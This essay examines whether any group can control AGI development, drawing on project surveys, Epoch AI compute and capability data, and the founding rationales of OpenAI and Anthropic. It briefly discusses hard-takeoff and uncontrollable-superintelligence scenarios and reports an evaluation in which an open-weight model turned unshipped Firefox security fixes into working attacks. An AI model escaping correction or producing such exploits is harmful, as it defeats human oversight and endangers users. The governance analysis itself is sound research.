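# Can anyone control the development of AGI, and should a group of researchers try?

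## What does it mean to control the development of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build one, and many researchers, including some who work for those companies, fear that the attempt could end in catastrophe. Some of these researchers want to steer the work by building AGI first, setting rules for everyone else, or slowing the whole field down. Their critics say that too many companies and states are involved for any group to control the outcome, and that trying wastes effort or does harm. The argument goes back to the early 2000s, when AGI was a fringe interest. The first workshop on the subject, in 2006, drew about 40 people, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by Wang (2007, last revised February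 2026).

### The basic terms

There is no universally accepted definition of AGI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, finds several competing interpretations of the word "general" alone, and considers any announcement that AGI has arrived a personal opinion. The lack of an agreed definition matters for control because people writing rules must specify what the rules cover. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and refers to an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Aguirre thinks such a system could replace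 whole companies or nations.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training requires computing power, or compute, which developers measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. It produces the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The company cannot undo the release.

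### Four things to decide

Controlling the development of AGI means being able to decide who builds it first, what methods they use, how fast they proceed, or whether anyone builds it at all. People who talk about "controlling AGI" often mean only one of these, and the four require very different amounts of cooperation.

A team doesn't need anyone's permission to build AGI first. A careful team that wants to beat a careless one only has to be faster. How much control this gives the team depends on how quickly AGI improves afterwards. If the first AGI can improve itself so fast that people have no time to react (a "hard takeoff"), its builder's choices determine nearly everything that follows. If progress is gradual, other teams will soon build AGI too, and the first team will have decided little.

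Methods include the design of the system, the amount of testing, and the choice between secrecy and publication. A developer chooses its own methods but not its rivals'. Careful methods may also be slow. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit concerned with AGI safety, guessed that the fastest route to AGI was a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms. He thought its architecture would be quite unlike one that designers would choose if they began from safety. If he was right, a group that insists on good methods will find it harder to be first.

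The speed of development is harder to control. One company can slow itself down, but the pace of the field depends on whoever carries on. Controlling whether AGI gets built at all is harder still, since a single determined holdout can undo a decision not to build it. Aguirre still wants governments to make that decision, with hard caps on the compute that developers may use to train and run models. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

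Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, called monitoring next to impossible. They imagined a hedge fund programmer quietly replacing government-permitted code with something cleverer, and doubted that anyone could write a test to distinguish harmless narrow AI from a step towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise such tests and reached no firm conclusion. The dependence on scarce chips weakens the 2012 argument, because a regulator can count chips without settling what "general" means. Counting chips helps much less with open-weight models, because somebody has already done the expensive training.

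### Control, steering and obedience

Controlling development means having the final say over one of those four decisions. Steering is weaker, and means changing the course of development without having the final say. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the difference on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. His academic work had begun from the question "Who — if anyone — controls technological change?" His answer is that the course of history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because a push in one direction may produce a reaction against it, sometimes just as strong. A new technology only makes something possible, but once one group gains a military or economic advantage from it, the others must adopt it too or lose ground.

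Dafoe was arguing with the social constructivists, historians and sociologists who studied how particular technologies came about and found people making choices throughout. In their view, talking about AGI as inevitable keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe agrees that people make the choices but denies that all choices are equally open, and he concludes that reformers should work where structural pressures won't cancel out their efforts. His career is a fair example of steering. He left a research centre he had founded and joined DeepMind to advise its leaders, so he can influence decisions that he doesn't make himself. The job also gives him a personal stake in the view that such influence matters.

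Keeping a finished system obedient is a separate, technical problem. Researchers usually call it alignment, though some confusingly call it "control". Everitt and colleagues list its parts: giving a system the right goals, making sure it keeps them, getting it to accept correction, protecting it from attack, and making its decisions intelligible. They cover public policy in a different chapter. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Aguirre argues that many dangers would remain even if alignment were completely solved, including the concentration of power in a few companies and war between states that fear a rival's AGI. Conversely, a group that had full authority over development but had not solved alignment would be unable to command the AGI it built.

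### How the question arose

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and would then far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from this "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had first approached the problem through design, setting out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* the features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need.

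The resulting plan was for a small, careful team to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The reasons for keeping the team small were largely practical. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared strategies by how many people their proponents had to win over. A "majoritarian" strategy requires building a political movement and defeating its opponents, which takes whole lives and some luck. A "local" strategy requires enough talent and money in one place. He thought local strategies were usually more plausible, and gave a hundred million dollars as an example of a sum that is hard but possible to raise. That comparison is now badly out of date. Aguirre puts yearly investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a team with a hundred million would be nowhere near the frontier.

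Ben Goertzel attacked the reasoning behind the plan in October 2010, in a post carried by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He knew the Singularity Institute well. He had held the title of director of research there, and it had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Lately its sympathisers had been writing to tell him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. Goertzel named their belief the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He said he could find no clear written argument for it, and so he put one together himself:

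- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values are only roughly human may drift into disregarding people.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

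Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. He also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible, since it would need a precise definition of "safe" and a physics that nobody would later revise. He proposed instead to build simple early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their behavior. Humanity could then choose its next step with better knowledge. He allowed that this might be a pause, but he ruled out a voluntary halt to technological progress as such.

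His opponents agreed with him there. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel list among their shared beliefs that AGI could threaten human existence and that people are unlikely to stop technological progress voluntarily. Muehlhauser instead proposed changing the order of progress by speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. Wang rejected this in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). He argued that an AGI's goals would shift with its experience, so its safety would depend on its education, and that nobody could work out how to educate a machine they did not yet know how to build. He also argued that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would also support making bird flu deadlier to learn about safety. Fourteen years later, Wang still argues in his introduction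 that AGI research should speed up.

The complaint about wasted effort has a slightly different origin. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up a phone call and the emails that followed it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared safety work to defusing a bomb. He wrote that such work could make it more likely that somebody builds a Friendly AI first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that none of them knew anything about bombs, so they should put their energy elsewhere. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and worried that their attempts to defuse the bomb might set it off. Both concerns were about ignorance rather than too many competitors, and Tallinn could count only two to five safety-conscious research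 groups in the world.

By 2013 the original plan had loosened. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky, Amodei and others that civilisation was not handling the problem, and that the mission was therefore to "just go do it". But the work did not have to happen at MIRI, he said, so long as the project doing it had shown far more concern for safety than any AI project of the day. He had little hope that handing safety results to a careless project at the last minute would work. Muehlhauser, meanwhile, was starting a reading group on a draft by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he described as "all about the strategic picture".

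That draft became *Superintelligence* (2014). Everitt and colleagues cite it for the worry that even if someone could build a safe, limited AI tool, developers might not be able to resist giving it wider abilities, especially with several organisations competing for the benefits. One well-behaved team would not solve this problem, because the pressure comes from its rivals.

### The two arguments as premises

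The case for steering has three premises:

1. AGI could cause a catastrophe.
2. How likely the catastrophe is depends on who builds AGI and how they build it.
3. Safety-minded people, meaning those whose stated main concern is this catastrophe, can change who builds AGI or how.

So they should try. The case against has three of its own:

4. Many companies and states are able to build AGI, or soon will be.
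5. No group can bind them all.
6. Effort that cannot bind them all achieves too little, and safety-minded people have better uses for it.

So they should put their effort elsewhere.

Few of the people quoted so far reject the claim that AGI is dangerous. Goertzel accepted it but denied that disaster was likely. The claim that the danger depends on who builds AGI is easier to dispute, and pessimists can do so too. Aguirre holds that a superintelligence would be inherently uncontrollable. If so, replacing a careless builder with a careful one gains little, and only the decisions about speed and whether to build are worth trying to influence. Wang's theory of education, however, supports the claim that the builder matters, since a badly raised AGI would presumably be worse than a well raised one.

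Someone can consistently believe that no group can control AGI development, by binding every developer, and that safety-minded people can steer it, by changing what some developers do. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 6 and how much partial influence is worth. If one reckless project anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, making nine out of ten developers more careful may only delay it. The same influence could be worth a great deal if the outcome depends mostly on the leading developer, or on habits that spread from one developer to the next.

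### Possible and desirable

Wang separates the question of whether anyone can build AGI from the question of whether anyone should, and the same distinction should be made about controlling its development. A group's ability to control it depends on the rest of the world, such as how many competitors there are, how visible their work is, and what they do when one of them slows down. Whether the group should have that power depends on what it would do, who could overrule it, and how long it would stay as careful as it was at the start.

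Goertzel and Pitt doubt both a government ban and control by a secretive elite, for independent reasons. They think a ban is improbable because states would fear falling behind. They distrust self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, and doubt that secrecy protects anybody for long, since outsiders can seize a closed project, its leaders can be subverted, and a member can defect with what he knows. A clever enough monitoring scheme would address the fear of falling behind, but not their objections to a secretive elite.

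An attempt at control can also do harm if it fails. Goertzel and Pitt expected that a widely violated ban would slow AGI somewhat but move the work from cooperative countries to rogue ones, which they judged could be far riskier than having no ban.

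## How many actors are building AGI?

The case against steering starts from the claim that many companies and states can build AGI, or soon will be able to. The number depends on what one counts. In 2020, at least 72 projects were working towards AGI. By late 2025, thirteen organisations had trained a model using at least roughly half the compute of GPT-4. About five companies were within six months of the best model in 2026, and two of them topped the ranking that November.

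### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt at a full list. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects in 30 countries. Baum went through eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 technical surveys and two online lists, then searched the web. The survey lists three projects as the largest: DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort to simulate the brain.

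Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, which now included Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been running in 2017. A recount of 2017 with the new methods found 70 projects. Over the next three years, 13 of those stopped and 15 new ones started.

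The authors counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, even a website update, and they included a group that disbanded in 2019. They nevertheless call 72 a lower bound, because they relied on published information and searched mostly in English. Six projects on the 2020 list had been at work in 2017 without any public trace, and the authors suspected that about as many were hidden in 2020. They also left out 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little evidence of doing so.

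Most of the 72 projects were small. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had around fifty or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain simulation projects based in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The total counts DeepMind and a hobbyist equally, so it is a poor guide to who might succeed. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that a few large projects might be making most of the progress.

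Eighteen projects had dedicated safety work under way. Another 12 acknowledged safety issues without working on them, four dismissed them, and the remaining 38 had no known public position, though some of these may have been careful in private. Companies did somewhat better than universities. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 at least acknowledged safety issues, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones.

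The authors also saw some reasons for optimism about cooperation. The United States hosted 32 of the projects and China five, and six of the nine projects with any Chinese presence also had an American presence. They found no large government project and no sign in the public record that any military was pursuing AGI for strategic ends. But 33 projects had published source code, which anyone could use.

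The surveys have a large gap because Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless the team said it was aiming at AGI. There were too many of these projects to survey one by one, and they would have dominated the results. All the leading models of 2026 came from deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched seven big technology companies for AGI projects and found none, even though one of the seven was Alibaba, now among the strongest Chinese developers. What a company said about AGI in 2020 was a poor guide to what it could build a few years later, so the more recent counts are based on models instead.

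### Organisations that have trained a very large model

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a list of models that took at least 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". OpenAI's GPT-4 reached it in March 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 such models from twelve organisations, and another 22 models may also have reached the threshold. Epoch later estimated that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which brings the number of organisations to thirteen.

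Many of these figures are rough. Most leading companies don't publish how much compute they use, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against known cases. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is on the list for a single model that Epoch places just over the threshold, with low confidence. The count is also cumulative, so it still includes an organisation that trained one such model and then gave up. And Epoch can only count models that somebody has disclosed, so it would miss a secret government project, just as Baum missed the hidden projects.

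The list also misses some capable developers, whom a regulator watching only for large training runs would have overlooked. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, two of the best Chinese models of their time, took only about 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations. Both fall below the threshold but score far higher than GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25.

### Organisations close to the best model

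To compare capability directly, Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives more credit for doing well on harder tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company six months behind the leader should score about seven points lower.

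In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score of any released model, at 159. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were about three points behind, and Meta about four. Moonshot was nearly eight points behind, and Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) a little over nine, which puts the three Chinese companies between six and a half and eight months behind. These gaps are uncertain because Epoch's margin of error for each model is several points wide, and the ranges for Moonshot and OpenAI overlap.

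Elon Musk's xAI probably also belongs in this group. When its Grok 4 model came out in July 2025, it matched OpenAI's o3. Training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which made it the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. xAI, now SpaceXAI, is one of the five leading developers whose chip use Epoch tracks, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

No company stays in front for long. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's calculations. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and to OpenAI again, and the new score often beat the old one by less than the margin of error. In November 2026, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our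 latest work*.

| What is counted | Number | American | Chinese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP (to September 2025) | 13 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection | ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Alibaba | Mistral (France), Aramco (Saudi Arabia) |
| Within about six months of the best model (2026) | About 5 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, probably xAI | Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu just outside | None |
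| Has held or shared the top score (November 2025 to November 2026) | 3 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | None | None |

Europe is nearly absent from this table, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Mistral is the only European company that has trained a model above the compute line, and its models are not among the most capable.

Having a model close to the best is only a proxy for being able to build AGI. Epoch tested six models, including the two November leaders, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If AGI requires a new idea, it could come from a developer that isn't in the table, perhaps one of the small projects in the 2020 survey. But if AGI comes from more of what has worked so far, the companies in the table are the likely candidates to build it.

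### How the number grows

In the spring of 2023, only OpenAI had a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Two years later, twelve organisations did. The number of organisations should grow in the same way at each higher threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

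To get these numbers, Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and the length of a run. It then assumed that the sizes of other notable models would be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold. Epoch expects about 60 models above 10^26 by 2030 if spending on the largest computing clusters levels off, and more than 500 if investors put in a trillion dollars.

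These are counts of models, and one company may train many. More importantly, the totals grow because the threshold is fixed while training budgets rise. Epoch also counted the models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three. Epoch's middle projection for 2030 is 11, and its cautious projection is still three. So the number of developers who can match today's models should grow very fast, while the number who can keep up with the leader may hardly grow.

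Money is the main reason. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The Chinese companies are also short of chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

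### How far behind are open-weight models?

Actors can use models with openly released weights without training their own. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. For the months since January 2026 it put the lag at four months, or eight points on its index. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies also publish weights, and the venture investor Tunguz (2026) noted a large release from Thinking Machines in July.

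The figures of four months and eight points don't quite match, because at 14 points a year, eight points should take almost seven months. They probably measure different things. One is how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open model, and the other is how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives both measures for June 2026, using a different index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. An open model can therefore match a closed model from a few months earlier and still score well below the current best.

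The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026, and was as good at it as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That is still good enough to do damage. When Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

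Running a capable model is getting easier too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI. If that pattern continued until AGI, and the companies just behind the leaders kept publishing their weights, anyone could download a model equal to the first AGI within months and run one at home in about a year. Either condition could fail, and a company or government may well decide that a model at that level is too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

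### The price of catching up

Even if nobody publishes the weights, others can train an equally good model later for less money, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year and the price of an operation stays the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The cost falls to $10 million, a hundredth of the original, after log 100 / log *r* years, which is about 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and about 2.6 years if *r* is 6.

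| Years from now | Cost if compute falls threefold a year | Cost if compute falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $0.8 million |

Yudkowsky once thought a small, careful team might raise a hundred million dollars. That amount would be enough after 2.1 years in the slow case and 1.3 years in the fast one, whether or not the team was careful.

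Threefold and sixfold are illustrative rates, and the true rate is hard to determine. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May got the same score with about an eighth of the compute. This doesn't show that efficiency improves eightfold every three months, because DeepSeek may have used compute more efficiently than Anthropic to begin with, and a follower can learn from a leader's published outputs. But it does suggest that sixfold a year is not an absurd upper case. The cost of running a model of fixed ability, which is separate from the cost of training it, has fallen faster still, by a factor of between nine and 900 a year depending on the task.

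The example leaves out that computing hardware gets cheaper per operation, which would bring the dates forward. It also leaves out factors that would push them back. A team has to pay for skilled staff, data and many failed experiments before the final run, and none of these becomes cheaper just because the final run does. The team also has to know the more efficient methods, which the leaders have good reason to keep secret. After training the model, it needs chips to run it on.

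The largest omission is the leaders' own progress. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that continued, by the time the billion-dollar model cost ten million, the leaders would be using about 60 times as much compute as at the start in the fast case and more than 800 times as much in the slow one. On the capabilities index, 2.6 years of progress at the recent rate comes to 36 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The newcomer would match the old billion-dollar model but trail the leaders by about as much as AI improved between early 2023 and early 2026.

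How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If causing a catastrophe takes the world's most capable system, perhaps because only that system could overpower everyone else's defences, latecomers matter little. If a fixed level of ability is enough, as it may be for designing a pathogen, everyone who reaches that level matters, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Better models might help people develop defences in the meantime, but someone would have to put those defences in place before the latecomers reached that level.

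### Which number matters for control

The small number of actors matters most for who builds AGI first. On present trends it will be one of about five American companies, and most likely one of three. Somebody who wanted to influence the first AGI would need to persuade a handful of boards and chief executives, and one national government. A new company trying to build it first would need billions of dollars a year. But unless the first AGI improves itself very quickly, being first may not matter much, since no lead after GPT-4's has lasted much more than three months.

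A handful of companies will choose how the first AGI is designed and tested, and good practice at those companies could matter a great deal. But organisations that may not exist yet will choose the methods used to build later ones, such as the fifth or the twentieth.

The speed of AGI development depends as much on the companies just behind the leaders as on the leaders themselves. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped tomorrow, Meta and xAI would continue from a few months behind, and the Chinese companies from roughly six to eight months behind. A pause by the top three alone would delay development by only three or four months, until Meta reached the same point. If Meta and xAI also paused, the delay would be six months or more. Either delay might be longer, because followers who learn from the leaders' models would have nobody left to learn from, and the Chinese companies have far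 less compute to advance on their own.

A lasting decision not to build AGI would have to bind everyone who could afford to build it, and their number would grow with time. At today's prices, it would have to bind about a dozen organisations in at least four countries. A few years after AGI first became possible for a billion dollars, it would have to bind everyone with ten million, including universities, mid-sized companies and nearly every government. Only something that keeps the price up, such as control over the supply of chips, could keep the number down. Keeping the number down would also require stopping every developer from publishing the weights of an AGI, since after that no one would need the ten million.

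## Why do people who fear AGI try to steer it by building it?

People who feared AGI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies that have recently held the top score. They expected someone to build AGI no matter what they did, and thought the result would be safer if they took part.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff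 would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. They and several others founded OpenAI that year.

Altman didn't explain in the email what was wrong with Google, which owned DeepMind, but Musk later did. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an AGI dictatorship. So part of the fear was about who would control a working AGI.

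Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the same argument, and several people have. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. In July 2023, when Musk was launching xAI, Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence for that reason. Within eight years, people who wanted a safer builder than Google had started three companies that compete with it, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

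### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a much more detailed argument for the company's existence, starting from the needs of safety research. Large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, and the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging its answers against written principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it. The company concluded that safety research needs an organisation that can work with large models and puts safety first.

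This argument doesn't require the organisation to win. It only has to stay close enough to the frontier to study the models that matter.

The other part of the case concerns other companies' models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's founders hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can use, and analyses of the risks so that the public can oversee AI companies better. It also argues for laws and competes for staff. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. When people accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He gives no figures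 and doesn't name the practices.

Altman's plan in 2015 was roughly to build safe AI before somebody else built unsafe AI. Amodei denies that this is what a "race to the top" means, but his reasons for rejecting a pause include part of the same argument. He considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

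Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy, since it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He now also wants the whole field to slow down.

### When does joining the race reduce the risk?

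A small model shows how much the answer depends on a few quantities. Suppose that somebody is certain to build the decisive system, meaning the AGI whose behaviour settles whether there is a catastrophe. If a new laboratory stays out, a rival builds the system, and the chance of catastrophe is *r*₀. If the laboratory joins, it has a chance *q* of building the decisive system itself, at a lower risk *r*₁. But its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds *a* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk after entry is

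*q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀ + *a*

This is lower than *r*₀ only if *a* is less than *q* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁).

If, for illustration, *q* = 0.25, *r*₀ = 0.20 and *r*₁ = 0.12, the limit is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, so the laboratory does more harm than good if its entry adds more than two percentage points of risk. Nobody knows the real values. The margin is narrow even though this laboratory is 40% less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe, because its caution helps only in the quarter of cases where it wins, while the extra hurry adds risk in all of them.

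The model so far assumes that someone will build the system anyway. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance nobody will build it if the new laboratory stays out, and that its entry makes building certain. The risk without entry is then 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. The risk with entry, before adding any risk from hurrying, is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.18, so entry no longer reduces the risk. Altman's "almost definitely" would have to mean considerably more than 90% for his plan to reduce the risk on these numbers.

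About five companies are close to the frontier in 2026, so the prediction that others will keep building AGI if one developer stops is much more likely to be right than it was in 2015. Some of those companies exist because their founders made the same prediction earlier.

In a race to the top, rivals copy the new laboratory's practices. If this cuts their risk by *s*, the limit on *a* rises to *q* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *s*. If *s* is two percentage points, the limit in the example rises from 2 points to 3.5. For a laboratory with a one-in-ten chance of winning, being copied would account for more than two-thirds of the limit. So if rivals do copy, Amodei's argument is better suited than Altman's to a crowded field, where no company can count on building the decisive system.

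### The cost of one more competitor

Anthropic at first tried to keep the acceleration small. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to offer Claude to users, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable. A company can avoid pushing the frontier this way while it is behind other companies, but not once it makes one of the two best models in the world.

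Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, replied to Amodei that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both. He might accept that tradeoff if the race to the top led to high enough standards, but he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have kept much of its influence without speeding up the field as much.

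Amodei answers that the leader has more influence. He could add that leads are now so short that one company holding back would change the pace only slightly. That argument is a better defense of a company already at the frontier than of the decision to found one. Nobody has measured *a* in either case.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a broader case against joining the race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She built a spreadsheet model in which two developers, Alice and Bob, divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, Bob puts everything into capabilities. Alice has a 50% chance of getting to AGI first if she does the same, and no chance if she puts everything into safety. Bob is also somewhat more likely than Alice to misuse AGI after winning. In the model, Alice still does best by working only on safety, though most people would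 probably tell her to race. Half of her safety work also benefits Bob, and a fairly safe AGI built by Bob is better than an unsafe one built by Alice.

Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and that the results are sensitive to the assumptions, including the 50%. Anthropic would also dispute that Alice can do useful safety work without building large models, since the need to build them for that work is its main reason for existing. But Grace only needs to show that racing isn't the obvious choice for someone who thinks a rival will race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she also argues that going fast is not clearly good for the companies even on selfish grounds, however hard they are racing.

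### Have rivals copied safety practices?

Grace's Alice and Amodei's race to the top both depend on good practice spreading from one company to another. The clearest recent test is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026, and Altman responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reviews what OpenAI promised them.

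| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records; no access to Slack, and limits on whom assessors may talk to |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed technical questions; nobody checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |
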